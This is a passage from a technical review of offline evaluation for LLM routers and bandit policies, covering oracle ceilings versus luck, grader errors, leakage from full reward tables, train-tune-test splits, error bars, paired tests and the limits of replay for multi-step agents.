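U − q = (R − q) + Δ

Better choices can reduce only R − q. Gaining the premium would require calling several models and knowing which answer was right.

The premium Δ is the same for every router, but its share of the gap, Δ/(U − q), grows as a router improves, because R − q shrinks. For a router at the ceiling, the premium is the whole gap. A claim that "40% of the routing gap is luck" therefore means little unless we know which router it describes.

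Chen illustrates this on 100 competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 test set. The union was 88.3% and the ceiling 85.0%, so the premium was 3.3 points. A simple router, which picked the model that had done best on the 25 most similar training problems, scored 79.7%. The premium made up 38.1% of its gap to the union. Always using the model that had done best in training scored 80.0%, and the premium made up 39.8% of that gap.

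### Eleven models and thirty responses per cell

Chen's main results use 30 responses from each of 11 open models to every question in three sets, including GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 96.3% | 82.6% | 50.4% |
| Single-commit ceiling | 99.0% | 87.7% | 82.7% |
| Union, if independent | 99.4% | 91.3% | 87.8% |
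| Premium (percentage points) | 0.371 | 3.542 | 5.100 |
| Premiums the success rates allow | 0 to 0.473 | 0 to 4.787 | 0 to 7.744 |
| Questions with a premium | 13 of 500 | 113 of 500 | 73 of 198 |

Among questions with a premium, the average premium was about 14 to 16 points in all three sets. GPQA-Diamond's overall premium is higher than GSM8K's because a much larger share of its questions had a premium.

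The ceiling itself may be far above what any router can achieve. On GPQA-Diamond it is 32 points above the best single model, but each question has only four possible answers. Suppose eleven models knew nothing, and each picked a random letter for each question and gave that letter every time. The ceiling would still be about 96%, because at least one model would be right on that share of the questions. No router could approach it without knowing the answers. Chen's models ran at a low temperature, a setting that makes responses less random, so some of their high success rates may come from repeated guesses. Recording more responses per question would not reveal such guesses, although it does reveal luck that varies between responses.

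The premium also depends on which models are available. On GPQA-Diamond, it was 0.55 points for the three Qwen models alone and 9.63 points for the six-model subset with the highest premium. Adding a model can reduce the premium. For example, if the new model always succeeds, the ceiling and the union both become 1, so the premium is zero.

Four months later, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) measured the premium on the same 500 MATH-500 problems with newer models. Llama-3.3-70B solved 76.2% of them on average, and two NVIDIA reasoning models, Nemotron Nano and Nemotron Super, each solved 96.1%. The premium for all three was 0.588 points, about a sixth of the earlier figure. The number of models and the settings also changed, so we can't attribute the whole drop to stronger models.

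The November study also shows that an oracle based on one response per model can be unreliable. Depending on which of the 30 responses Chen used, the oracle scored from 97.4% to 98.6% with all three models, and from 95.2% to 98.0% with only Llama and Super. The pair's 2.8-point range is far larger than its premium of 0.215 points, or the 0.58 points between its better single model and its ceiling.

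Calling all three models once each gave at least one correct answer on 97.99% of problems, and so did calling Nano three times. So on these problems, the union's advantage over the ceiling came from having more attempts, and using different models added almost nothing.

### Why the ceiling is hard to measure

With one response per cell, every estimated success rate is either 0 or 1. The highest estimate in a row is 1 whenever any model was right, so the estimated ceiling equals the oracle's score and the estimated premium is zero. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how much of the oracle's score is luck.

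Extra draws help, but slowly, because the model with the highest average on a prompt often has it because of lucky draws. In the two-model example, the estimates would average as follows.

| Responses per model | Estimated ceiling (true value 0.50) | Estimated premium (true value 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
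| 100 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of responses, so halving it takes about four times as many. This is a difficult case because the models are equally good. If one model always succeeded, there would be no error.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this bias in *The Capability Frontier*. They collected ten responses per cell from 21 models on 16 benchmarks. One method calculates the ceiling from increasing numbers of responses, fits a curve to its decline, and estimates where it would level off. The other is a statistical model in which the success rate depends on a prompt's difficulty and topic, and on each model's aptitude for that topic.

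In simulations, the simplest curve needed about 50 responses per cell to fit well. With only ten per cell, Fowler and colleagues used a more flexible curve. They checked this approach against simulated data and their statistical model, but the corrected figures are still uncertain because the curve has five parameters and at most ten points to fit.

| | Average score on 16 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
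| Ceiling, uncorrected | 89.4% |
| Ceiling, corrected | 88.8% |
| At least one success, one response per model | 91.7% |
| At least one success, ten responses per model | 95.2% |

The correction lowered the average ceiling by only 0.6 points, but it lowered the ceiling on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, by 4.5 points. The bias was much larger for cost, averaging 37.5%. Costs vary widely between responses, and the uncorrected oracle favoured models whose recorded responses happened to be cheap, so it underestimated the cost of routing.

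The paper's subtitle says that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. This figure is how much errors fall from the best single model to the last row of the table, which requires 210 calls per prompt and a free judge that is never wrong. For a router that calls one model per prompt, Fowler and colleagues' corrected ceiling corresponds to a 54% reduction.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Routing Plateau* that random variation explains little of the gap between routers and the oracle. The best of their 21 routing methods was still roughly 10 to 30 points below the oracle on each of five benchmarks.

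To find out whether lucky answers had caused this gap, they collected ten responses from each of nine models to 5,000 test prompts from one benchmark. They labelled each model right or wrong on each prompt by majority vote over its ten responses. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. Its lead over the best router's original score, 0.684, fell from 14.3 points to 13.3. (They didn't rescore the router with the new labels.)

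However, majority voting rounds each success rate up to 1 or down to 0, so the one-point drop does not estimate the premium. Suppose two models each succeed 60% of the time on a prompt. The ceiling is 0.60, and an oracle with one response per model averages 0.84. If six correct responses out of ten count as a majority, the majority-vote oracle averages 0.87, and with more responses its average would approach 1. If both models succeed 40% of the time, its average would approach 0, although the ceiling is 0.40. These errors partly cancel across a benchmark, but the premium could still be larger or smaller than one point.

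The figures from the three research groups therefore measure different things:

- Chen's 3.5 points on MATH-500 is the difference between the union and the ceiling. The equivalent figure from Fowler and colleagues is 2.9 points (91.7 minus 88.8), which is fairly similar given their different models and tasks.
- Fowler and colleagues' 0.6 points is the bias that remains in the estimated ceiling after ten responses per cell.
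- Lu and colleagues' 1.0 point is the effect of replacing single responses with majority votes.

They agree more than these numbers suggest. Even a premium as large as the 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond would explain only about a third of Lu and colleagues' 14.3-point gap, which they attribute mainly to the difficulty of predicting which models will answer a particular prompt correctly. Training on 13 times as many prompts, using larger text encoders and fine-tuning them raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

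Luck affects results much more on some prompts than on others. In the same benchmark, prompts that at most three of the nine models answered correctly made up 14% of the test set but accounted for about 65% of the gap. If all nine models had a 10% chance of answering such a prompt correctly, an oracle choosing from one response per model would average 61%, six times the 10% ceiling. Majority voting would remove nearly all of those lucky successes, so the small drop in the oracle's score suggests that few prompts were this extreme.

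### When the grader is wrong

Recording more draws doesn't help if the grader keeps making the same mistake. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) ran four Gemma 4 models on 51,689 prompts without random sampling and used a language model to judge the responses. They also compared the chosen letter with the answer key on two multiple-choice sets, MMLU (general knowledge) and MedQA (medicine).

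| | MMLU, judge | MMLU, answer key | MedQA, judge | MedQA, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 42.4% | 53.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Largest model | 58.3% | 82.1% | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Gain from the largest (points) | 15.9 | 28.9 | 50.7 | 40.4 |

The largest model looked about half as useful on MMLU under the judge's scores as under the answer key, but more useful on MedQA. A router trained on the judge's scores might use that model too little for general knowledge questions and too much for medical ones.

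Length limits caused some of these errors. Garg and Sagtani allowed 256 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per response on MMLU and 512 on MedQA, which cut off 65% and 57% of the responses. The judge often marked these down even when the model had already identified the right answer. Their program also couldn't find an answer letter in 12.4% of the smallest model's MMLU responses, compared with 5.4% of the largest model's. They excluded the responses without a letter from the answer-key figures. Counting them as wrong would increase the largest model's gain on MMLU from 28.9 to about 31 points.

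They also estimated how many questions no model could solve, but their answer-key estimates are the largest model's error rates, 17.9% on MMLU and 16.7% on MedQA. A smaller model may have correctly answered some of the questions the largest model got wrong, so the true shares are probably lower.

A high token limit avoids most truncation. In the November study, Chen allowed 65,536 tokens, and only 31 of 45,000 responses reached the limit. Of those, 25 were repeating the same text. A limit of 8,192 tokens would have lost about 5% of Nano's correct answers and 7% of Super's.

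Wrong answers that a grader marks as right inflate the oracle's score much more than a router's. Suppose a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers. A router that calls one model per prompt gains at most two percentage points. But on a prompt that none of eleven models can solve, the oracle gets credit if the grader accepts any of the eleven answers, which happens about 20% of the time if the grader's errors are independent.

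The choice of grader can also matter more than the premium. In Chen's July data, replacing a simple text comparison with a program that recognises equivalent mathematical answers raised the MATH-500 ceiling from 83.7% to 87.7%. The scoring method can even change which fixed option is best. Lee scored the same two runs in seven ways, and four different models came first, alone or tied. When only answers that were right in both runs counted, Claude Opus 5 came first if responses that hit the length limit were marked wrong, and Qwen3.7 Plus came first if they were left out.

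### How many draws to record

To score a policy that will meet each row once, it is usually better to add prompts than to repeat them. With N prompts and k responses per cell, the standard error of a fixed router's score is

√( (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / k) / N )

where p is the success rate of the router's chosen model on a prompt. More responses reduce only the E[p(1 − p)] term, whereas more prompts reduce both. Suppose the chosen model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 30% on the rest.

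| Data | Responses per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one response each | 1,000 | 0.0155 |
| 1,000 prompts, ten responses each | 10,000 | 0.0102 |
| 10,000 prompts, one response each | 10,000 | 0.0049 |

Repeats are more useful if no further prompts are available, or if the goal is to measure how well the router does on exactly these 1,000 prompts. In the second case, ten responses per cell reduce the standard error from 0.0122 to 0.0039. If rows will repeat in the stream, each cell needs at least one response for each time its row will appear.

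Measuring the ceiling or the premium takes many more draws. Chen recalculated the July premiums using only some of the 30 responses and averaged the results over eight orderings.

| Responses per cell | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 1.12 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 2.37 | 3.56 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.02 | 4.40 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 3.40 | 4.76 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 3.54 | 5.10 |

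The premiums estimated from ten responses were about 85% of those estimated from 30, and the estimates from twenty were 93% to 96%. The estimates were still rising at 30 responses, so the true premiums may be somewhat higher.

An evaluator with a small budget can use half of the responses to choose the best model for each prompt and the other half to score it, so that the chosen model's luck in the first half doesn't affect its score. This estimate of the ceiling tends to be too low because the choice is sometimes wrong. The usual estimate tends to be too high, so the ceiling probably lies between the two. In the two-model example, with two responses per model, the split estimate averages 0.50 and the usual one 0.69.

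The evaluator can repeat just a sample of the prompts. Collecting 30 responses from each of eleven models to each of 500 prompts takes 165,000 calls, less than half of the 401,467 needed to fill RouterBench once. If those prompts are a random sample of the table, their average premium roughly estimates how far the full table's oracle is above the ceiling. Most of the repeats can go to prompts that no model gets right consistently. On GSM8K, at least one model was right all 30 times on 485 of the 500 questions, so those questions added nothing to the measured premium.

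A budget for finding grading errors is better spent on another grader than on more responses. Garg and Sagtani recommend checking the judge against an answer key wherever one exists and setting length limits that cut off fewer than 5% of responses.

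## How should policies be tuned and compared on one finite dataset?

Once a full table exists, replaying a policy takes very little compute, so an evaluator can try hundreds of settings and repeat each replay in hundreds of row orders. But choosing the settings on the same rows that produce the final score makes that score too high on average. Error bars that reflect only the different row orders may also be far too narrow.

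### How a full table leaks into the policy

Replay hides the rewards of unchosen options from the policy, but the evaluator can see them all and may accidentally use them to help the policy (leakage).

Tuning a policy on the same rows used to test it usually inflates its score. In the six-row example, the policy earned 2.0 by trying A, B and C in that order, but it would have earned 4.1 by trying B first, then A, then C. When rows are independent, the order makes no difference on average, so an evaluator who tested both orders and reported only the 4.1 would be reporting luck. Exploration settings do affect performance, but the setting that does best on a particular stream usually owes part of its lead to luck too. A live service can't rerun the same month of traffic with every setting and keep the best result.

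An evaluator might also use the whole table to prepare the policy's inputs. Rescaling or compressing the prompt embeddings this way usually does little harm, because it reveals information about later prompts but not about rewards. Calculating a prompt's difficulty from the share of models that answered it correctly is much worse, because that share comes from the hidden rewards.

Tsai and Tran's reward formula for NeuralUCB contains a constant taken from the whole table. They rescale the cost c of a call as

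c̃ = log(1 + c) / log(1 + C_max)

where C_max is the highest cost in the dataset. Substituting this into their reward for an answer of quality q, which is q · exp(−λc̃), gives

r = q · (1 + c)^(−κ), where κ = λ / log(1 + C_max)

C_max therefore affects the reward only through κ, the strength of the cost penalty, so changing it has the same effect as changing λ. C_max gives the policy no information about which model suits which prompt, and the same κ applies to every policy, so this leak is unlikely to have favoured NeuralUCB.

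A bigger drawback is that the reward depends on the most expensive call in the dataset. Suppose λ is 1 and the highest cost is $0.10. A correct answer that costs $0.01 then earns 0.90. If the dataset also contained one call costing $0.20, the same answer would earn 0.95. A free model with an average quality of 0.92 would be the better choice in the first case but not in the second. *ParetoBandit* avoids this problem by using fixed limits based on market prices, from $0.0001 to $0.10 per thousand tokens.

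NeuralUCB's helper label could be a more serious leak. Tsai and Tran use a yes-or-no label for each prompt to train the network when to apply its exploration bonus, but they don't explain how they compute the label. If it records whether the bonus led to a better choice, computing it requires the rewards for both the model chosen with the bonus and the model chosen without it. When those models differ, a live router would receive only one of these rewards. An evaluator can rule out this kind of leak by keeping the reward table in a separate program that returns one reward per round, so any code that needs another entry will fail.

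A warm start on separate rows is legitimate, but the replayed score doesn't account for the work of collecting that data. *ParetoBandit*'s router starts with estimates fitted to 8,374 prompts, each answered by all three of its models. That took about 25,000 calls, for a test stream of 1,824 prompts. With no spending limit, the warm start reduced average regret over the stream from 87.0 to 55.0. A service without such data shouldn't expect the lower figure, but it might not need as much data, since a random sample of 1,680 prompts did as well as the full set with a similar starting setup.

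A random split also favors warm starts, because the training prompts come from the same benchmarks as the test prompts. *ParetoBandit* tested warm starts without that match. Estimates fitted only to school mathematics problems still beat a cold start, with a median regret of 60.9 compared with 78.2. Swapping the rewards of the cheapest and best models in the training data raised the warm start's median regret to 106.9.

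Letting a policy make new choices on old rows, as BaRP did in training, can also give it information a live router would not have, because each pass can reveal another entry in the same row. Rereading its own history is harmless, since a live router could do that too.

### Separate rows for fitting, tuning and testing

An evaluator can prevent most of these leaks by splitting the table into three parts before doing anything else:

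1. Set aside the test rows. Keep related rows, such as translations of the same question, in the same part.
2. Use the fitting rows to prepare anything the policy needs before the stream begins, such as scales, features and starting estimates.
3. Replay the tuning rows with each candidate setting, and choose a setting by a rule decided in advance.
4. Freeze the settings and replay the test rows to get the final score. The policy still learns during this stream, but the evaluator makes no further changes.

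If the evaluator dislikes the final score, changes the policy and tries again, the test rows have become tuning rows.

*ParetoBandit* follows this procedure closely. Taberner-Miller divided 11,983 prompts into 8,374 for fitting, 1,785 for tuning and 1,824 for testing, with the same mix of nine benchmarks in each part. The method for compressing prompt embeddings was derived from about 46,000 other prompts. Taberner-Miller compared 42 combinations of exploration and forgetting rates on the tuning prompts, running each combination with 20 different random seeds.

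Taberner-Miller also tuned the cold-start version separately, which gave it an exploration rate five times that of the warm-start version. Giving it the warm-start version's settings would have made the comparison unfair. Any other baseline also needs its own tuning for a fair comparison. If a new policy gets 42 attempts at finding good settings and its rivals get one each, part of its lead may come from the extra tuning.

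The tuning stream should be about as long as the test stream, because the best amount of exploration depends on how long the policy will run. In Slivkins's analysis of Explore-First, the best number of tries per option grows roughly like T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. Tuning on a stream one-tenth as long would therefore set exploration at about a fifth of the best amount. *ParetoBandit*'s tuning and test streams differ in length by 39 prompts.

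A small gap remains because two of the experiments repeat the first 608 test prompts at the end of the stream. This probably makes little difference, since the router gradually discounts old results. When a prompt returns 1,216 rounds later, its first result has only about 2.6% of its original weight.

The choice of grader can also affect results, much as tuning a setting can. Taberner-Miller used DeepSeek-R1 as the grader partly because it gave larger gaps between models than two other graders did, and larger gaps tend to make routing look more valuable. When Taberner-Miller repeated the unlimited-budget test with all three graders, the cold-start router's regret was 52% lower than that of random choice under DeepSeek-R1, and 54% and 61% lower under the other two. The router's advantage over random choice therefore didn't depend on using DeepSeek-R1.

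### Which errors more shuffles can reduce

Even with clean tuning, the score can differ from the policy's true expected reward for four reasons.

| Source of variation | What reduces it | Do more shuffles help? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the rows | More orders | Yes |
| The policy's own random choices | More seeds | Yes, if each shuffle has a new seed |
| Luck in the recorded outcomes | More rows, or more draws per cell | No |
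| Choice of rows | More rows | No |

If the evaluator averages S replays of N rows, the variance of the result is roughly

(V_order + V_policy) / S + (V_outcomes + V_rows) / N

where the first two terms are variances per replay and the last two are variances per row. Increasing S can make the first fraction as small as we like, but it leaves the second unchanged.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of ordinary benchmark scores in a similar way. If a model's success rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the choice of questions accounts for a third of the variance. Sampling more answers per question can remove at most the other two-thirds.

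*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises benchmark error bars that come only from rerunning the same questions. For example, suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, another gets 52, and neither ever changes its answers. The second model will lead by two points every time the test is rerun. But a new set of 100 questions would typically change each model's score by about five points.

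*ParetoBandit*'s error bars have the same limitation because they come from resampling the 20 seeds, not the prompts. At one budget, the router achieved 92% of the most expensive model's quality, with a 95% interval of 92% to 92%. The warm-start router's regret was 55.0, with an interval of 54.3 to 55.7. If regret per prompt had a standard deviation of 0.08, for instance, sampling variation in the 1,824 prompts alone would widen that interval to about 48 to 62.

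The choice of data can affect results more than anything a seed controls. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) varied one source of randomness at a time in five tasks, including image classification and predicting how molecules bind. Resampling the data produced the most variance. Changing a network's random starting weights or the order of the training examples generally produced less than half as much. Repeating the search for good settings produced about as much variance as changing the starting weights. These were ordinary training runs with full feedback, so row order may matter more for a bandit policy, whose early choices determine what it learns next.

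Bouthillier and colleagues recommend repeating the whole procedure, including tuning, on many random splits of the data. This uses more of the table than a single split, but the results aren't independent because the test sets overlap. Suppose we score a fixed router on 100 random test sets of 1,824 prompts, drawn from the same 11,983. Treating them as 100 independent results would make the standard error about four times too small, because repeated splits add no new prompts.

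To estimate how much their results could vary, Li and colleagues drew 100 random subsamples from more than four million visits to Yahoo!, each containing about half of the visits, and ran three learning policies on each subsample. The standard deviation of the click rate was 2.4% of its average for ε-greedy, 1.4% for UCB and 1.1% for LinUCB. Each run used a different subsample, so these figures include the effect of which visits were chosen.

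This method is also easy to apply to a full table. For a simple average, scores on random halves of a table vary about as much as scores on new tables of the original size would. For a learning policy, this estimate of the variation is only approximate, because the policy has only half as long to learn on a half-sized table.

### When the first row decides the whole run

In Li and colleagues' coin-flip example, the first context determines whether the policy earns 1 or 0 in every later round, although its expected reward is 0.5. Any significance test that treats the rounds as independent fails here. Over 10,000 rounds, all the rewards are the same, so the calculated standard error is zero even though the score differs from the expected reward by 0.5.

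Suppose we compare this policy with one that does the opposite, picking the good option forever after tails and the bad one forever after heads. Averaged over coin flips, both earn 0.5 per round. But in any single run, one beats the other in every round, so a row-by-row comparison would make the difference look certain.

Reshuffling the table helps, unlike lengthening the stream, because it changes which row comes first. The standard error from row order is about 0.05 with 100 shuffles and 0.005 with 10,000. But the average over many shuffles approaches the share of heads in the table, which may differ from the true probability. In a table of 1,000 rows, that share is typically off by about 0.016, and more shuffles do not reduce this error.

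Real policies can have a milder version of this problem. In 2 of *ParetoBandit*'s 20 cold-start runs without a spending limit, regret was more than twice the median for all the policies tested. The standard deviation between runs was 24.8, compared with 1.6 with a warm start. A live service runs its policy only once, so this spread is worth reporting to indicate how bad an unlucky run could be. The standard error only indicates how precisely the average was measured.

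Li and colleagues note that some bandit algorithms, such as UCB1, have proven limits on how far a run's reward can stray from its expected value. They considered a single run on a large dataset quite reliable for the three policies they tested.

### Comparing two policies on the same rows

Suppose two fixed routers, A and B, process the same 1,824 prompts. They get the same result on 1,642 prompts. Of the other 182, A wins 100 and B wins 82, so A is ahead by 18 prompts, or 0.99 percentage points.

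To find the uncertainty, we calculate the difference in each row, dᵢ, which is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The paired standard error is

SE = √(Var(d) / N)

Var(d) is 182/1,824 − (18/1,824)², or about 0.0997. Dividing by 1,824 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0074, or 0.74 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −0.5 to 2.4 points. If the routers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 82 would happen about one time in five.

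Neither router learns, so A would win by 18 prompts in every shuffle, and averaging over 20 or 2,000 seeds would leave the standard error at 0.74 points. If A's true advantage is 0.99 points and the routers still differ on about 10% of prompts, an evaluator would need about 8,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5% significance level.

Without pairing, the uncertainty would be even larger. If both routers are right about 80% of the time, treating their scores as independent gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference between them. Pairing removes the variation they share, since a prompt that is hard for one router is usually hard for the other. In this example, pairing reduces the uncertainty as much as tripling the number of prompts would.

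Using one recorded table makes pairing especially effective. When both routers choose the same model for a prompt, they receive the same recorded answer, so the difference in their scores is exactly zero. In a live test, each router would make its own call, and one answer might be right and the other wrong. This would add noise to the comparison, although the expected difference would still be zero.

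Learning policies should also see the rows in the same orders, so that no policy gets an easier start. The evaluator can average the difference between two policies on each row over all the orders, then calculate the standard error from the 1,824 row averages. Treating 20 replays as 36,480 separate results could make the standard error up to 4.5 times too small. The standard error from the row averages still leaves out how different rows would have changed what the policies learned. Rerunning both policies on random halves of the table includes that effect.

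Questions about the same passage, or derived from the same original question, tend to have similar results, so a table containing them should be resampled by passage or original question, not by row. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this similarity, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics questions into ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples paraphrases by original question. It also cites a 2026 study by Messing which found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

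Comparing many policies makes false positives more likely. Five policies make ten pairs. If all five were equally good and the ten tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level. The Holm correction addresses this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. Evaluators can use existing software for these methods, such as the library described in *evalci* (2026), which handles paired comparisons, related questions and multiple tests.

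### Finding costly failures in 824 recorded trials

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, September 2026) illustrates the value and limits of shared shuffles. The study used a bandit policy to decide which tests to run on a GPT-4o-based agent that handled airline requests, such as cancelling a booking. Its data covered 70 test scenarios and 824 recorded trials, with 6 to 17 trials per scenario.

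The options here are the scenarios. When a policy picks one, it receives the next recorded trial for that scenario and can't use that trial again. Only failed trials earn points, from 1 if the task only involved looking something up to 5 if it involved an irreversible action. The aim is to find as many serious failures as possible with a limited number of trials.

The main policy uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each scenario and draws one rate at random from each range. It multiplies each rate by the points for a failure and picks the scenario with the highest result. The contextual version also predicts failure rates from features of the task, such as whether it involves a payment, so it has some information about scenarios it hasn't tried. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury avoid two of the leaks described earlier by taking these features from the task's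 definition and fixing the weight of the predictions in advance.

They compared it with several simpler policies, including one that spread trials evenly. Another, the risk-aware rule, picked a scenario at random 10% of the time and otherwise picked the one with the highest observed failure rate multiplied by points. The table shows each policy's points as a share of those earned by an oracle that always takes the remaining recorded failures worth the most points.

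| Trials | Even spread | Risk-aware rule | Contextual Thompson sampling | Oracle's total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.9% | 82.1% | 86.1% | 250 |
| 100 | 26.4% | 81.3% | 79.7% | 470 |
| 300 | 37.0% | 82.5% | 90.1% | 1,006 |
| 700 | 81.2% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 1,057 |

With 50 trials, contextual Thompson sampling earned about 3.5 times as many points as spreading trials evenly. The risk-aware rule was only four percentage points behind, so most of that advantage didn't require Thompson sampling. Even a rule that used only observed failure rates, not points, reached 66.5%.

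The score counts every failed trial, so a policy can score well by running the same bad scenario repeatedly. Someone looking for new kinds of failure would learn less from the repeats than from the first failure. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied ones.

The policies converge at larger budgets because the recorded trials run out. At a budget of 824 trials, every policy would use the whole collection and earn the same total. The oracle's average falls from 5.0 points per trial at 50 trials to 1.5 at 700. In a live test, the average could stay near 5.0 if a scenario with an irreversible action failed every time, because the evaluator could keep running that scenario.

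Once the recorded trials in the better scenarios run out, even a good policy has to choose worse ones. The agent never failed in 24 of the 70 scenarios. Contextual Thompson sampling used 2.8% of its first 50 trials on these scenarios, compared with 34.2% for the even spread, but its share had risen to 23.4% by 700 trials. If the 24 scenarios hold about a third of the recorded trials, the other 46 hold about 540, so any policy that runs 700 trials must use at least about 160 trials, or 23%, on scenarios where the agent never failed. The results at 700 trials are therefore weak evidence of how the policies would compare in a long live test.

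Maji and Ghose Chowdhury shuffled each scenario's trials into 30 different orders and ran every policy on the same 30. At each of seven budgets, they used paired tests to compare contextual Thompson sampling with the risk-aware rule and with a version that ignored the task features, making 14 tests in total. After the Holm correction, the features helped significantly at 50 and 100 trials but not at larger budgets. At 50 trials they added 10.9 points, about the value of two irreversible failures. Contextual Thompson sampling also beat the risk-aware rule significantly at 50, 300 and 500 trials. Its largest lead was 76.1 points, at 300 trials.

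These tests show that the differences are consistent across shuffles of this collection. They don't account for uncertainty from the choice of the 70 scenarios, from which outcomes were recorded, or from how another agent would behave. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury describe the shuffling as the only source of randomness, although several of the policies also make random choices. The 14 tests also omit the main comparison with the even spread, though that gap is too large for shuffling to explain.

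A small p-value can mean little here. At 700 trials, contextual Thompson sampling was 2.6 points (0.24%) behind the risk-aware rule, with a p-value of about one in a million. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury sensibly dismiss the gap as unimportant in practice. More shuffles would shrink the p-value further without providing evidence about other scenarios.

Repeating the comparison on random halves of the scenarios, with the budgets halved too, would give a rough idea of how much the results depend on the choice of scenarios. The original set of replays took about 15 minutes and required no new model calls, so 100 repetitions would take about a day.

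## What if a choice changes what happens next?

A fully logged table can't represent rewards that depend on earlier choices, but such rewards are common. An agent's first command can change every later one, a viewer can tire of similar videos, and a higher minimum price can change what buyers bid. In these cases, replay can rank policies in the wrong order, no matter how many rows the table has.

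### A ranking that reverses

Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.2 if the policy also chose it in the previous round and 0.6 otherwise, while option B always gives 0.4. An evaluator who records the reward from choosing each option for the first time gets a table with 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B in every row. An evaluator who takes A's rewards from a service that always picks A gets 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B.

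| Policy | Replay on first-time rewards | Replay on repeat rewards | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.6 | 0.2 | about 0.2 |
| Alternate A and B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

On the first-time table, "always A" ranks first. When run live, it ranks last, because it receives a reward of 0.6 only in the first round. Alternating between A and B ranks first live because every A follows a B. Replay can't reproduce this result with either table, because when every row holds the same two rewards, alternating scores halfway between them, so it can't rank above both of the other policies.

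This problem affects learning policies too. The simple policy from the six-row example tries each option once and then picks the one with the best average. In replay, it settles on A. In live use, A's average falls as the policy repeats A. If the policy breaks ties in favour of A, it picks B in every round from the seventh on and earns 0.4 per round. It never learns to alternate, because it keeps a single average for each option and so can't detect that A recovers after a rest.

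The evaluator can easily handle this example by recording both of A's rewards, tracking the previous choice and revealing whichever reward applies, much as replay can track a router's remaining budget. This works when the relevant part of the past is known and small, but for a software agent that part includes every command the agent has run and every file it has changed.

### Switching models partway through a task

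A language-model agent repeatedly issues a command and reads the result before issuing the next one. Some routers now choose a model for each step. Testing such a router by replaying a recorded run means substituting another model's output at one step and assuming that the rest of the run would have stayed the same. Gonuguntla (2026) tested this assumption in *The Replay Gap* by continuing live runs with a different model.

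The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues where tests check whether the agent's fix works. The two models were compressed versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, with a limit of 50 steps per run. They ran at temperature 0, a setting where a model always picks the most likely next token. For each task, Gonuguntla did the following:

1. Run one model to the end of the task.
2. Start a fresh copy of the environment and repeat the recorded commands up to a fork point, 30% or 70% of the way through.
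3. Give the other model the conversation so far and let it finish the task.
4. Do the same again with the original model, as a control.

The controls measure how much a run changes without a switch. The environments were restored almost perfectly, since only one of 11,702 repeated commands returned a different status code from the original. With 30 tasks, three setups and two directions of switching, the experiment took about 900 runs.

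| Switch | Fork point | Later actions changed, control | Later actions changed, switched | States still valid, control | States still valid, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 67% | 94% | 27% | 3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 49% | 75% | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small | 30% | 23% | 90% | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 16% | 61% | 86% | 39% |

"Actions changed" is the edit distance between the two lists of commands after the fork, as a share of the longer list. "States still valid" is the share of the original run's later actions that the new run reproduced before the first difference. Switching models changed 61% to 94% of later actions, well above the controls in every case. After an early switch, replay would have scored at least 92% of the later steps in situations that never arose in the new run. About three-quarters of early switches changed the very next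 command.

These measures compare the exact text of each command, so if two models open the same file with slightly different commands, that counts as a change. Some of the "invalid" states were therefore probably equivalent in practice.

Changes in the final outcome matter more. They occurred in five of the 358 switched runs and in none of the 359 controls. In three of these runs, switching to the large model solved a task that the small one had failed, and in the other two, switching to the small model failed the only task that the large one had solved. If switching made no difference, the chance that all five changes would occur in switched runs would be about 3%. But the five changes involved only three tasks, and the chance for three independent changes would be about one in eight. The outcome changes alone are therefore weak evidence that switching affects outcomes.

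Gonuguntla also tested a simple replay evaluator. To predict the result of switching to a model, it looked up how that model had done on the same task when it worked alone. It was right on 351 of 356 switches, but nearly every run failed, so predicting failure every time would have been right on 353. Only five cases involved a success, either predicted or real, and replay was wrong on all five. It missed all three real successes and predicted two that didn't happen. (These aren't the same five cases as the changed outcomes. Replay correctly predicted failure for both switches that lost a solved task.)

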